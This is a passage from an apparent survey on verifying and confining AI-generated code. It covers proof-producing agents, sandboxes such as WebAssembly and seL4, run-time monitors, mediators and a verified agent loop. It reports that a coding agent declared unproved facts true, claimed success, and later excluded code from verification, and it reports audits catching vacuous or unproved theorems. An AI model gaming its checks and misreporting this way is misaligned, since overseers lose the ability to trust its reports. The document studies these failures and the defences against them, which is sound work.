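Such stores are hard to test because messages can arrive in many orders. One of the specifications requires that clients always see their own changes. If a client adds one to a counter through one machine and then reads the counter through another, the second machine may not have received the update yet. Each machine can therefore record how many updates it has received from each client. The client sends its own count with every request, so the machine can check that it has all of that client's updates before answering.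 A proof must show that clients see their own changes for every order of events.

Agarwal and colleagues compared their system with two general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.6. All three received seven specifications in Rocq and had to produce a working store and a proof for each. Each coding agent succeeded on two. They tended to finish the program before attempting the proof, so they discovered a bad design only after building everything on top of it. Both companies have since released stronger models.

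The system that Agarwal and colleagues built succeeded on all seven. It develops the program and the proof in small steps, and Rocq checks each step. Their simplest example is a counter with two requirements: a new counter reads 0, and adding one raises the reading by 1. The agent might represent the counter as a list whose length is the count. It can prove the first requirement at once and mark the second "Admitted", so that Rocq accepts it for now without a proof. Rocq then checks whether everything written so far fits together.

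If the agent gets stuck, a second agent suggests intermediate claims that might help. If the design seems to be the problem, the second agent studies the failed attempts and proposes a new design. The system also measures the speed of each finished program and uses the results to guide later designs. One of its stores handled up to three times as many requests as a published verified store with the same specification.

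Rocq accepts files that mark unproved claims as "Admitted", so a file can pass Rocq's check without a complete proof. A separate script looks for unproved claims and trivial theorems. With this audit, 20 of 21 runs produced a genuine proof, and the other run did not finish. When Agarwal and colleagues removed the audit, only seven runs produced a genuine proof. Nine left claims unproved or added assumptions, and five ended with vacuous theorems, which were true but did not constrain the program. The script follows fixed rules and involves no language model, so an agent's arguments cannot affect its result.

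The theorems cover the stores as written in Rocq's own language. To run a store, the system translates it into OCaml and adds software for sending messages between machines. The theorems also depend on the specifications, which people wrote. One came from an earlier project called Chapar, and an expert helped write the other six over a few days.

### Writing the specification as well

In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents read published standards for encryption and secure communication, write their own specifications, then write programs and prove that the programs met those specifications. The software ranges from encryption algorithms to a messaging client that runs without a general-purpose operating system.

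The agents worked in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada designed for verification. The tool GNATprove turns each program and its specification into logical formulas and passes them to automatic solvers. When the solvers cannot prove a formula, GNATprove reports which one and often gives a counterexample. The agent then corrects the program or adds a missing step to the proof. A human supervisor set the general direction and reviewed the results but wrote no code, specifications or proofs.

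The finished collection has 77,700 lines of code and 49,280 proved formulas. People wrote one component, a hash map that accounts for 1,800 of the lines and 5,039 of the formulas. The solvers could not prove two of the remaining formulas, so the agent proved them in Isabelle.

For most of the software, the proofs establish only that certain runtime errors, such as arithmetic overflow or reading outside an array, cannot occur. For a few components, including the AES cipher and the standard hash functions, they also show that the code computes the result defined by a mathematical model. None of the proofs establishes that a communication protocol is secure.

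Several mistakes survived even though every formula had a proof. One was in a program for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines. Both sides of an SSH connection derive their encryption keys by joining four values and hashing the result. The values are a shared secret *K*, a hash *H* of the opening exchange, a letter *X* that identifies the key, and a session identifier. The agent put two of them in the wrong order:

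| | Values in the order hashed |
|---|---|
| The standard | *K*, *H*, *X*, session identifier |
| The agent's program | *K*, *X*, *H*, session identifier |

No formula covered the order, so the proofs succeeded. The opening exchange with OpenSSH, a widely used implementation of the protocol, also succeeded because it does not use the derived keys, but the first encrypted packet failed. Two copies of the agent's program would have derived the same wrong keys and communicated without error, so only a test against independent software could expose the mistake.

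Another mistake affected FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme that comes in several sizes. The agent's code packed two bits of the message into each number, which is right for the smallest size and wrong for the larger ones. The code never overflowed or accessed memory outside its arrays, so it satisfied everything the agent had specified. It also passed the official tests for the smallest size, but the tests for the larger sizes revealed the error.

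A program can compute the right answer and still leak a secret key through how long it takes to run. Proofs about a program's output cannot detect this. Philipp used two measurement tools to check for such leaks, but these tools are tests and can miss some.

SPARK lets a programmer declare that a fact is true without proving it. When the agent could not prove some formulas for the encryption scheme ML-KEM, it cheated by declaring the missing facts true, then reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and Philipp added a rule against this to the agent's instructions. The agent later did much the same thing by excluding sections of code from verification. Some exclusions are legitimate, such as those for code that communicates with the network, so Philipp relies on the written rule and human review to control them.

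A specification written by a model could still help with the narrow coverage of fuzz harnesses. Lim and colleagues had agents read each library's code and documentation and extract rules for using it, such as "read from a stream only while it is open". The agents then wrote a new harness that interprets its input as a list of calls and skips any that break the rules. A proof about such a harness would cover every program that uses the library correctly, including one that reads twice from the same stream.

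The new harnesses use 89.3% of the libraries' functions on average. Lim and colleagues reviewed the harnesses by hand and found that none needed rewriting. But if a rule is too strict, the harness skips legitimate calls and the proof misses any bugs they would trigger. The proof can also fail for a correct library, because a rule that is too loose lets the harness make calls that no library is meant to handle.

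They have published the harnesses as a challenge but have not yet proved them. The proofs are harder because the calls can come in any order and any number. For the stream library, the prover would need an invariant that the current position never passes the end of the stream. The faulty library breaks that invariant, so trying to prove it would expose the bug.

A model may also write the mathematical description of the program that it reasons about. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a case in which Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's Claude Code, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to describe an existing software kit in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed real bugs. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but they point out that the proofs apply to the model's own description and specification. A proof may not hold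 for the code if the description differs from it.

Human review of specifications is not fully reliable either. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used three AI systems to examine CLEVER, a collection of 161 programming tasks with reference specifications in Lean. They found arguable errors in 80 specifications that CLEVER's creators had accepted.

### What machine-written proofs cost

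The available figures suggest large savings, though they measure different things:

| Work | With language models | By people |
|---|---|---|
| One verified key-value store, from Agarwal and colleagues | 6.9 hours and $106 on average | 9 to 12 months for the proof of an earlier store |
| FrodoKEM in SPARK, from Philipp | About 6 hours of supervision | About 6 weeks for a junior developer |

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that their system is about 200 times as fast as an expert. Their most expensive store cost $155, and the slowest took 11 hours. These figures exclude the few days an expert spent on the six new specifications, which now take more human time than the proofs.

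For FrodoKEM, six weeks is about 240 working hours, or 40 times the six hours of supervision. Philipp lowers the ratio to about 20 after counting time spent on review and on preparing the agent's instructions, and calls the comparison illustrative because it rests on one case. FrodoKEM, ML-KEM and the SSH program together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees.

At these prices, a producer could afford a new proof whenever a program changes substantially, though an urgent repair might have to wait several hours. Lim and colleagues list two ways to make the proofs about open-source libraries less expensive: using fewer tokens (the units of text by which AI companies charge) to generate each proof, and reusing proofs about code that several libraries share.

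Checking has become slower as the proofs have grown. Necula and Lee's host could check a packet filter in about a millisecond, fast enough to do it each time someone installed one. A full run of GNATprove on Philipp's collection takes hours, which is acceptable before a software release but too slow for an operating system that must decide immediately whether to run a new program.

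## Running any program inside a verified sandbox

A program that arrives without a proof can still run safely if something confines it to its own memory. Operating systems usually do this by giving each program its own process, and the processor blocks access to the memory of other processes. But communication between processes is slow. *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues, 1993) reports that sending one byte to another process and back took about 205 microseconds on a DECstation, compared with 0.1 microseconds for an ordinary procedure call.

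Software fault isolation places the untrusted program in the same process as its host and confines it by adding instructions to its machine code. A call into the confined program took 1.1 microseconds. Necula and Lee's certified packet filters ran about 25% faster than filters confined this way.

### Masking an address

The method divides memory into segments. All addresses in a segment begin with the same bits. Real addresses have 32 or 64 bits, but eight are enough for an example. Suppose the host gives the program the data segment that runs from 0101 0000 to 0101 1111, and the program tries to write to 1100 0111, which belongs to the host. Two added instructions change the address before the write:

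| Step | Address |
|---|---|
| The program supplies an address | 1100 0111 |
| AND with 0000 1111 clears the first four bits | 0000 0111 |
| OR with 0101 0000 sets them to the program's segment | 0101 0111 |

The write now lands in the program's own data. Masking leaves an address that already begins with 0101 unchanged, so it has no effect on a correct program's writes. A faulty program may damage its own data but not the host's. Wahbe and colleagues also describe a version that checks the first bits and halts the program if they are wrong, which makes faults easier to find but takes four instructions instead of two.

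Masking works only if the program cannot bypass it. Machine code can compute an address and jump there, so a hostile program might jump straight to the write and skip the two masking instructions before it. To make such a jump harmless, the method reserves a register for masked addresses. Only the masking instructions may change that register, and every write to a computed address must use it. A program that jumps straight to the write therefore uses the address left by the last masking, which is still inside its segment.

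The program must not jump outside its own code either. Otherwise it could enter the middle of a host routine, or store new instructions as data and jump to them. The method therefore keeps code and data in separate segments and masks computed jumps so that they land in the code segment. The program can leave the sandbox only through a table of entry points that the host controls.

In the experiments, a modified C compiler added the masking. The host did not have to trust the compiler, because a checker confirmed before a program was loaded that no write or jump could use an unmasked address. The checker needed no certificate because it looked for a fixed pattern in the code. It rejected any program that lacked the pattern, even a harmless one.

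Masking writes and jumps slowed programs by 4.3% on average. Masking reads as well raised the slowdown to 21.8% on the DECstation and 17.6% on a DEC Alpha. Unless reads are masked, the program can read everything in the host's process, including any passwords or keys.

### A proved checker for Native Client

Google's Native Client used software fault isolation to run machine code from websites in the Chrome browser. On 32-bit x86 processors, the hardware could keep reads and writes within fixed memory segments as long as the program never changed the registers that defined them. The checker mainly had to verify that the program contained no forbidden instructions.

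That is difficult on x86 because instructions vary in length, and the same bytes can mean different things depending on where the processor starts reading. The bytes B8 CD 80 00 00 load a number into a register. If a jump lands on the second byte, the processor reads CD 80, which is a system call on Linux.

Native Client therefore divided code into blocks of 32 bytes and required an instruction to begin at the start of each block. Before every computed jump, the program had to clear the last five bits of the target address, which rounded it down to a multiple of 32. For example, 1011 0110 became 1010 0000. The jump could then land only at the start of a block. The clearing instruction and the jump had to be in the same block, so that no computed jump could land between them. The checker could examine fixed jump targets in advance.

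Early versions of Google's checker had bugs that attackers could exploit, as entrants showed in a contest that Google ran. Morrisett, Tan and colleagues (2012), in *RockSalt*, wrote a new checker and proved it correct in Rocq. In simplified form, their theorem is:

> ∀*p*: the checker accepts *p* ⇒ every run of *p* accesses only its data segments and executes only its own code

The theorem assumes that the host loads the program correctly, with code and data in separate segments. The proof defines a state as safe if the segment registers and the code are unchanged and the checker has recognised the next instruction. It then shows that every accepted instruction leads from one safe state to another. A masked jump needs two steps, one to clear the bits and one to jump. By induction, the program stays safe however long it runs.

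RockSalt's checker has about 80 lines of Rocq code. Google's has about 600 statements, though it also handled floating-point arithmetic and some other instructions that RockSalt leaves out. Most of the x86 detail is in tables produced by a verified generator. The tables recognise ordinary instructions, fixed jumps and masked jumps, and the checker rejects everything else.

RockSalt checked a C program of about 200,000 lines in 0.24 seconds, while Google's checker took 0.90 seconds. An earlier verified system for ARM processors took about 2.5 hours to check a program of 300 instructions, because it built a new proof for each program. RockSalt's proof covers the checker itself, so new programs don't need their own proofs.

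Morrisett and colleagues timed a version of the checker that they had translated into C by hand, so the proof does not quite cover it. They compared this version with Google's checker on more than 2,000 generated programs, and the two always agreed. The proof also relies on a model of the x86 processor, which they had tested on over 10 million instruction executions. A later tool, uwplse's *SaltShaker*, still found seven bugs in the model, which its developers then fixed.

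### WebAssembly

In 2017 Google announced that it would phase out Native Client in most of Chrome in favour of WebAssembly, a compact instruction language that browsers and servers translate into machine code. Compilers for C, Rust, Java, Python and many other languages can produce WebAssembly, so a single sandbox can run programs written in any of them. Bosamiya, Lim and Parno (2022), in *Provably-Safe Multilingual Software Sandboxing using WebAssembly*, point out that WebAssembly has fewer than 200 instructions, while 64-bit x86 has between 1,500 and 6,000, depending on how one counts.

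Several features of the language make programs easier to confine:

- Each instruction has fixed types for its inputs and results. The instruction `i32.add`, for example, takes two 32-bit integers and returns another. The host checks the types before the program runs.
- A program keeps its data in a linear memory, a row of bytes numbered from zero. It has no way to express an address in the host's memory, and reading or writing past the end stops the program.
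- Control flow is structured. A jump can go only to the start of a loop or the end of a block that encloses it. A program can also call a function by its position in a table, but the host first checks the position and the function's type.
- A program can affect the outside world only through functions that the host explicitly supplies.

Some compilers use unmapped memory to avoid checking bounds on every access. WebAssembly forms an address by adding two numbers, each below 2³², so the sum is below 2³³, or 8 GiB. Lucet, a WebAssembly compiler that the cloud company Fastly used, reserved 8 GiB for each program and left the upper half unmapped, so any access to that half made the processor raise a fault. This works only if the compiler ensures that both numbers are below 2³².

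The language definition rules out sandbox escapes, but a compiler bug can still allow them. Past bugs include integer overflows, mistakes in reading the program file, and optimisations that moved a check after the access it protected.

### Verifying a WebAssembly implementation

Running WebAssembly in a verified interpreter avoids relying on an optimising compiler. Conrad Watt formalised the language in Isabelle in 2018 and proved that its type system is sound. His work exposed several errors in the official specification. The WasmCert project extends this work in Isabelle and Rocq. But interpreters are slow, so a verified one is more useful as a reference for testing faster implementations.

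VeriWasm leaves the ordinary compiler in place and checks the machine code it produces. Johnson, Thien and colleagues (2021), in *Доверя́й, но проверя́й* (Russian for "trust, but verify"), designed it for the Lucet compiler. VeriWasm tracks which registers hold the start of linear memory and which hold numbers below 2³², and it accepts a memory access only if the address combines them correctly. It also checks the stack, global variables, calls and jumps. Lucet's output is harder to check than Native Client code because Lucet may move or merge checks after inserting them.

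Johnson and colleagues proved in Rocq that any program VeriWasm accepts stays in its sandbox. While writing the proof, they found four checks they had forgotten, including one for functions that fail to restore the registers they use. The finished tool detected all 11 flaws collected from earlier sandboxes and accepted all 119 harmless modules they tried, 103 of which were Fastly customers' programs. The median check took 1.7 seconds and the longest about three minutes, which is fast enough for nightly builds but too slow for a browser loading a page.

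Bosamiya and colleagues report that VeriWasm missed a flaw that let programs escape the sandbox, because its specification confused signed and unsigned numbers. *Isolation Without Taxation* (2021) later extended VeriWasm to check that a program restores the registers its caller relies on, so that the host can call it without extra code to save and clear them. Wasmtime, another WebAssembly system, has since replaced Lucet.

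Bosamiya and colleagues instead built a compiler, vWasm, and proved that its output is always confined:

> ∀*p* ∀*n*: if vWasm turns *p* into machine code, the first *n* steps of that code access only the sandbox's memory

The proof needs to cover only the part of the compiler that adds the checks. Earlier parts can contain mistakes, because the verified part makes whatever they produce safe. The proof took about two person-years, compared with six for the proof of CompCert, a C compiler that provably preserves the meaning of programs.

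vWasm's programs ran two to three times as fast as interpreted ones but 3.5 to 7.5 times slower than the output of other compilers. The checks were not to blame, since switching them off changed the running time by only 0.2%. The rest of the compiler does little optimisation, and its developers could improve it without touching the proof.

A second compiler, rWasm, took one person-month to develop. It translates WebAssembly into the safe part of the language Rust, whose compiler rejects code that could misuse memory. On average, its programs were between 3% and 26% slower than those of three leading alternatives. But the user has to trust the whole Rust compiler, which nobody has verified.

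Researchers have applied formal proof to part of Cranelift, the compiler in the widely used Wasmtime. *CLIR* (2026) describes Cranelift's lowering rules, which specify the machine instructions that replace each pattern in a program. A rule might replace "multiply by 8, then add" with one instruction that does both. But if the original multiplication keeps only 32 bits and the new instruction keeps 64, the result could be an address far beyond the unmapped region. To verify a rule, a solver searches for inputs on which the pattern and its replacement give different results, and proves that there are none.

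According to *TrustMee* (2026), researchers have verified Cranelift's instruction-lowering rules in this way. A separate checker examines how the compiler assigns values to registers, and developers continuously test that step with random programs. Cranelift's public record lists two past compiler errors on x86 that could have let a program escape the sandbox. *TrustMee* uses Wasmtime to run code that checks evidence about a remote computer's hardware and software. It still treats both Wasmtime and Cranelift as trusted. *CLIR* is a new tool that finds bugs in Cranelift by random testing.

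### A verified just-in-time compiler

Browsers compile JavaScript while it runs, using a just-in-time compiler that predicts how the program will behave. If an addition has so far received only small integers, the compiler generates fast integer code with a guard that checks the types. If the addition later receives a string, the guard fails and the program continues in a slower interpreter. The compiler removes guards that seem redundant. If it removes one that was needed, the program may treat a number as a memory address.

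Attackers often exploit such mistakes. According to figures cited in *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026), all the Chrome exploits that attackers were caught using between 2021 and 2023 began with memory corruption. In 60% of cases, the bug was in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine.

SafeJIT is a small JavaScript engine with a compiler of this kind. Ebner proves that its finished executables for RISC-V and x86-64 never execute an illegal instruction or access memory without permission. The theorem holds for every command line and every set of files, and so for every JavaScript program, and it covers machine code generated while the program runs. Ebner first proves that a model of the compiler produces safe code for every function and every history of types, and then that the real compiler writes exactly the code that the model would.

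AI agents wrote the engine and its proof in four weeks under one researcher's guidance. The engine has about 6,500 lines of C and the proof about 485,000 lines of Lean. The problems exposed by the proof included a failure to check whether the processor had cleared old instructions from its cache before running new ones.

SafeJIT supports only a subset of JavaScript that excludes closures, exceptions and `eval`. Its theorem is weaker than a sandbox theorem because it guarantees that every system call is well formed, but not that the program had permission to make it. The theorem also does not rule out a write to the wrong object in writable memory, although claims established inside the proof do.

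The WebAssembly systems and SafeJIT leave different things to trust:

| System | What the proof covers | What remains trusted |
|---|---|---|
| VeriWasm, from Johnson and colleagues | The analysis that accepts or rejects code | The disassembler, the translation into a simpler language, the WebAssembly runtime |
| vWasm, from Bosamiya and colleagues | The step that adds checks | The assembler, the step that prints assembly code, the x86 model, the proof tools |
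| SafeJIT, from Ebner | The whole executable | The models of the processor and of a Linux process, the proof tools |

### Isolating whole processes with seL4

A sandbox inside a process has to control the machine code it runs, but an operating-system kernel can isolate processes that contain any machine code, because the processor checks each memory access against tables that only the kernel can change. This isolation guarantee depends on the kernel, which is why the proofs about seL4 matter.

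In seL4, a process can use an object, such as a region of memory or a communication channel, only if it holds a capability for it. A capability is an unforgeable token that specifies which operations its holder may perform. By distributing capabilities, the system designer sets a policy for which processes may affect which others.

The kernel's developers first proved that its C code behaves as its specification requires. In 2011 they added a theorem about integrity. Suppose the system moves from state *s* to state *s*′ while process *a* is running:

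> if object *x* differs between *s* and *s*′, then the policy allows *a* to modify *x*

There is also a proof that processes cannot gain more authority than the policy allows by passing capabilities to one another. A program written by a language model therefore cannot change a protected process's memory, whatever sequence of system calls it makes.

A confidentiality theorem followed in 2013. Under this theorem, if two runs of the system differ only in information that the policy hides from a process, that process observes the same things in both. A proof about the kernel can cover every such pair of runs, whereas a run-time monitor observes only one run.

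The confidentiality theorem requires a fixed schedule for switching between groups of processes, because otherwise a process could learn about another's activity from the timing of its own turns. The theorem does not cover information that leaks through the processor's timing, and both theorems depend on the hardware behaving as modelled.

### What a confined program can still do

Confinement certifies that a program can access only what its host gave it, but the program may still compute wrong answers. When Bosamiya and colleagues tested vWasm with random programs, they found more than 15 errors in it that could make a program produce incorrect results, though none compromised the sandbox. The WebAssembly standard also requires a program to stop when it reads or writes past the end of its memory, but vWasm usually masks the address instead, so the program may continue with corrupted data.

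A program can also misuse its permissions. For example, a program that tidies a folder needs permission to delete files there, but the sandbox cannot determine whether it is deleting the right ones. Catching a permitted but wrong deletion requires checking what the deletion is for. Similarly, a program with access to a customer list and the internet can send the list to anyone. The host can prevent this by withholding access to one of the two, but some tasks need both.

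The functions that the host supplies must also be designed carefully. If one of them opens any file by name, the sandbox's memory protection is largely irrelevant, because the program can read secrets through the host. Bosamiya and colleagues' guarantee excludes badly designed host functions, excessive use of time or memory, and leaks through the processor's side effects.

### How people run model-written code today

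Many developers now accept code from language models without reading it line by line, a practice known as vibe coding. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (Ge, Mei et al., 2025) lists containers and cloud execution platforms among the environments where coding agents run programs.

In a container, the Linux kernel gives a group of processes a limited view of the machine's files, network and other processes. All containers on a machine share that kernel, so a kernel bug can let a program escape. Nobody has verified the Linux kernel as a whole. gVisor reduces this risk by handling most of a program's system calls itself, but it has no proof comparable to seL4's. If developers can compile their code to WebAssembly, they can run it in Wasmtime, which is partly verified.

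Some systems restrict the language as well. *STELP* (Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool developed at the bank Capital One for running Python code from language models. An administrator chooses which parts of Python to allow and which outside functions a program may call. STELP rejects code that uses anything else. It executes accepted code one statement at a time and limits how long calls to outside functions may take.

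Shinde and colleagues tested STELP on 634 short programs. It blocked all 470 unsafe ones, which included endless loops and attempts to read private files, and ran 98.1% of the 164 safe ones. A language model had made the unsafe programs by inserting known kinds of flaw into the safe ones, so the perfect score is weak evidence that STELP would stop an attacker who studies its rules and looks for a gap. In a separate speed test, the median program took 0.19 milliseconds longer than in ordinary Python, though one took 520 milliseconds longer.

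## Checking each action against a specification at run time

A sandbox fixes in advance which resources a program may use. A run-time monitor can apply finer rules because it checks each action just before the program performs it and can consider the program's earlier actions. For example, it might let a program read files and send messages, but not send a message after reading a file.

### What a monitor can enforce by halting a program

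Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out what a monitor can enforce if it can only observe a program's steps and halt the program before a forbidden one. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way. He specified policies for such monitors as security automata. A security automaton consists of:

- a set of states, *Q*, which store what the policy needs to remember about the run so far
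- a set of initial states, *Q*₀
- a set of input symbols, *I*, which represent the steps a program can take
- a transition function, δ, which gives the possible next states for each state and input symbol

The monitor runs the automaton alongside the program and looks up each step before the program takes it. If δ gives a next state, the program takes the step and the automaton changes state. If δ gives none, the monitor halts the program. The rule against sending messages after reading a file needs two states:

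| Current state | Program reads a file | Program sends a message | Any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file read | Change to "file read" | Stay | Stay |
| File read | Stay | No next state, so halt | Stay |

Schneider showed that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties. Write *P*(σ) for the claim that the policy allows the run σ. His argument rests on three limits:

1. The monitor observes a single run, so the policy must judge each run on its own. A policy that compares runs, such as "behave as if the secret file did not exist", does not qualify.
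2. The monitor cannot predict later steps. If a finite beginning τ breaks the policy, the monitor has to halt the program by then, because the program might never take the steps that would put things right. Every continuation of τ must therefore break the policy too: ¬*P*(τ) ⇒ ∀σ: ¬*P*(τσ).
3. The monitor has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps. If *P*(σ) is false, it must already be false for the first *i* steps of σ, for some number *i*.

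Any policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property. When a designer wants a policy that is not a safety property, a monitor can sometimes enforce a stricter one instead. For example, the rule against sending after reading stops a program from leaking a file by message, but it also blocks messages unrelated to the file.

A monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. "No user waits more than ten seconds for the printer" is a safety property, because a violation can be detected once ten seconds have passed. But time keeps passing after the monitor halts the program, so the user may go on waiting. A monitor could enforce a version that counts the program's steps instead of seconds, since a halted program takes no more steps.

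The monitor must receive every relevant step, and the program must be unable to alter the automaton. Receiving every step can be difficult because, as Schneider points out, a system may offer many ways to send a message, some of them obscure. The rule works only if the automaton's definition of "send" includes them all.

### Monitors that hold actions back

Suppose a program transfers money by withdrawing it from one account and then depositing it in another, and the policy requires every withdrawal to have a matching deposit. Between the withdrawal and the deposit, the run violates the policy. A monitor that can only halt the program must either forbid the withdrawal, which prevents all transfers, or allow it and risk the program stopping before the deposit.

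*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analyses a stronger monitor called an edit automaton, which can suppress a program's actions and insert actions of its own. For example, it can hold back a withdrawal while reporting to the program that it succeeded, then carry out both the withdrawal and the matching deposit when the program requests the deposit. If the program never requests the deposit, neither happens. Databases use the same idea to prevent transactions from taking effect only partly.

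Edit automata can enforce what Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties. For an infinite run σ, such a property satisfies:

> *P*(σ) ⇔ infinitely many finite beginnings of σ satisfy *P*

Under a renewal property, an infinite run is valid exactly when it keeps returning to a valid point. The transfer rule is a renewal property because each completed transfer brings the run back to such a point. To enforce the property, a monitor must also be able to decide whether any finite run satisfies it, and a program that does nothing must count as valid. Renewal properties include every safety property and some liveness properties, such as "a program that does anything must eventually write an audit record".

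A monitor that holds back a program's actions until the sequence so far is valid cannot enforce the rule "every opened file is eventually closed". A program can follow this rule while always having at least one file open, by opening each new file before it closes the previous one. After the first file is opened, the sequence so far is never valid because a file is still open, so the monitor would hold the program's actions back forever.

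Many actions also cannot be delayed while the program continues. A monitor cannot report an email as sent, wait for the program to receive a reply, and then decide whether to send the email. It has to decide before the email leaves the machine, as it does for any action with effects that cannot be undone.

### A mediator for device drivers

Hu and colleagues propose a mediator for irreversible effects. Their main example is a device driver, the software that turns requests from the operating-system kernel into commands for a hardware device. The generated driver only plans and has no access to the device. The mediator, which is fixed and handwritten, issues every command.

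The mediator holds a specification of each operation. For writing to a disk, the specification fixes most of the command and leaves one choice to the driver:

| Part of the command | What the specification requires |
|---|---|
| Operation | A write, as the kernel requested |
| Disk address, length and source in memory | The values in the kernel's request |
| Slot in the device's queue | Any slot that is free |

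The specification also lists the possible outcomes, which are success, a device error and a partial write. Suppose the kernel asks for a write to blocks 100 to 107 from a region of memory called *B*. The request goes through up to four steps:

1. **Observe.** The driver asks which queue slots are free and which memory it may use. The mediator answers and issues a token that the driver cannot forge. The token identifies the request and the information the driver received, and it has an expiry time.
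2. **Propose.** The driver submits a command with the token. A faulty or hostile driver proposes to write eight blocks from *B*, starting at block 200.
3. **Validate.** The mediator takes a lock, so that nothing changes during the check, and confirms that the token is still current. It then compares the command with the kernel's request. Since 100 ≠ 200, it rejects the command, and nothing reaches the disk.
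4. **Commit.** If the driver had proposed block 100, the mediator would have sent the command to the disk, read the actual result, updated its records as the specification prescribes, and reported the result to the kernel.

Validation uses up the token whether the command passes or fails, so a driver cannot turn one request into two writes by resubmitting the same proposal.

Without the mediator, the write to block 200 could destroy data, and the usual protections would miss it. The IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of memory a device can access, would allow the command because *B* is the right source and the unit does not check disk addresses. A permission check would also allow the command, because block 200 is a legitimate place to write. Tests would miss the fault if the driver misbehaved only at addresses that no test uses. To detect the error, a check must compare the command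 with the request.

If the mediator works as intended, the effects that reach the device always form the beginning of a sequence the specification allows. Hu and colleagues call this committed-trace safety. This property depends on a correct specification, correct code for interpreting the specification and issuing commands, and a stated model of what happens in a crash.

### Six conditions for mediation

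The disk example works because each command closely matches an entry in the specification. Hu and colleagues give six conditions that a system must meet for this kind of checking. They contrast the driver with a file system whose mediator can inspect only the individual blocks that the file system writes to disk.

| Condition | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility | Each effect shows which operation it belongs to | A disk command is labelled as a write, but a change to a directory block could come from creating a folder, deleting one or corrupting one |
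| Observable inputs | The mediator can observe everything the specification depends on | Whether a user may create a folder depends on the user's identity, which block writes do not carry |
| Correlatability | The mediator can group effects by operation and put them in order | Each driver proposal is one operation, but block writes from different operations mix without labels |
| Completeness | Every external change passes through the mediator | Memory that the driver shares with the kernel would let it bypass the check |
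| Enumerable outcomes | The specification lists every result an effect can have | A disk write succeeds, fails or stops partway |
| Explicit durability | The program has to ask for data to survive a crash | A successful write may still be lost in a power cut unless a separate command flushes it to permanent storage |

The first three conditions depend mainly on where the designer places the mediator. A file system specification describes operations such as creating a folder, so the mediator should check requests to create folders. If it could inspect only block writes, it would have to work out which operation each write belonged to, which would require reimplementing much of the file system. Engineers can meet the other three conditions at any level, for example by removing shared memory or adding an explicit flush command.

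Even at the right level, mediation can require a lot of state. A mediator for a driver needs to track only queue slots and memory permissions, but one for a file system would have to keep the whole directory structure and a digest of every file to detect when the generated code returned the wrong data.

### The case against relying on proof alone

An alternative is to prove the driver correct and then give it direct control of the disk. Hu and colleagues object that this is safe only under four assumptions:

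- The generator supplies a checkable proof for every new version.
- The model of the hardware is complete and correct.
- The tools that turn the verified program into machine code introduce no errors.
- The code that runs is the code that somebody verified.

If any of these is false, the driver can still issue a harmful command. They concede that the objection does not apply to a system verified down to a trusted model of the machine. They also think proofs are useful alongside a mediator, because the mediator would reject fewer of a verified driver's proposals.

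The mediator also depends on a correct specification and on adapter code that turns an approved command into signals for the device. A misunderstanding of the hardware could make that code wrong, just as it could undermine a proof about the driver. Hu and colleagues' trusted base has the advantage of staying the same when the driver changes, so engineers can examine it once and could even prove it correct. They do not claim that it is smaller.

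The position paper comes with no implementation, so nobody yet knows how large the mediator would be, how much its lock would slow the disk, or how often a driver would have to replan because its information was out of date.

### Proving the layer around an AI agent

Moon and Varshney did verify a mediator, although it enforces a simpler, permission-based policy. They worked with PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines for building AI agents. An agent in PocketFlow is a graph whose nodes carry out steps such as reading a file. A dispatch loop receives an action from the language model and decides which node runs next. The verified version accepts four kinds of action and enforces three rules:

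- The agent may read files only inside its workspace folder.
- It may call only the tools on an approved list.
- It must stop after a set number of steps.

The Dafny proof, which allows for any action the model might return, compares two descriptions of the loop. One is an abstract machine that is simple enough to prove safe directly, and the other follows the loop's actual operation. Three facts connect them:

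1. The two machines start in matching states.
2. Whenever they are in matching states and the detailed machine responds to an action *a*, the abstract machine can respond to *a* with a matching event, and they again end in matching states.
3. If the abstract machine's step obeys the policy, so does the detailed machine's step.

By induction, every run of the detailed machine matches a safe run of the abstract one. The result has this form:

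> ∀*a*₀, *a*₁, *a*₂, …: every event that the loop emits in response to these actions obeys the policy

When the model returns a forbidden action, the loop emits an event that has no effect.

Dafny then compiles the verified loop to Python, where a short piece of connecting code passes the real model's actions to the loop. Moon and Varshney ran this version on a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events.

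AI models wrote the specifications and proofs. The pipeline ran four times on two agents, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. Dafny verified every proof, taking between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds for each path through an agent's graph. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens. In one run, the theorem about approved tools was vacuous because the specification never recorded a tool call, and the pipeline's automatic checks did not detect this.

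Anyone who relies on the result has to trust:

- the policy
- the definitions that match the detailed machine's states and events to those of the abstract machine
- the claim that every effect available to the agent goes through the loop
- the code that parses the model's output and passes it to the loop as an action
- Dafny's verifier and its compiler to Python

The theorem also does not cover concurrency, timing, or faults in Python, the operating system, or the hardware. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running the verified loop inside a sandbox.

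The strength of the guarantee depends on how narrow the actions are. If one action could run any command the model supplied, the theorem could still hold, but it would hardly restrict the agent. Even a narrow rule has to be defined carefully. The proof defines a file as "inside the workspace" if its path starts with the workspace's path. If the check only compares text, it accepts "/work/../secret" when the workspace is "/work", although that path leads outside the folder.

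### Cedar, a policy engine with a proved model

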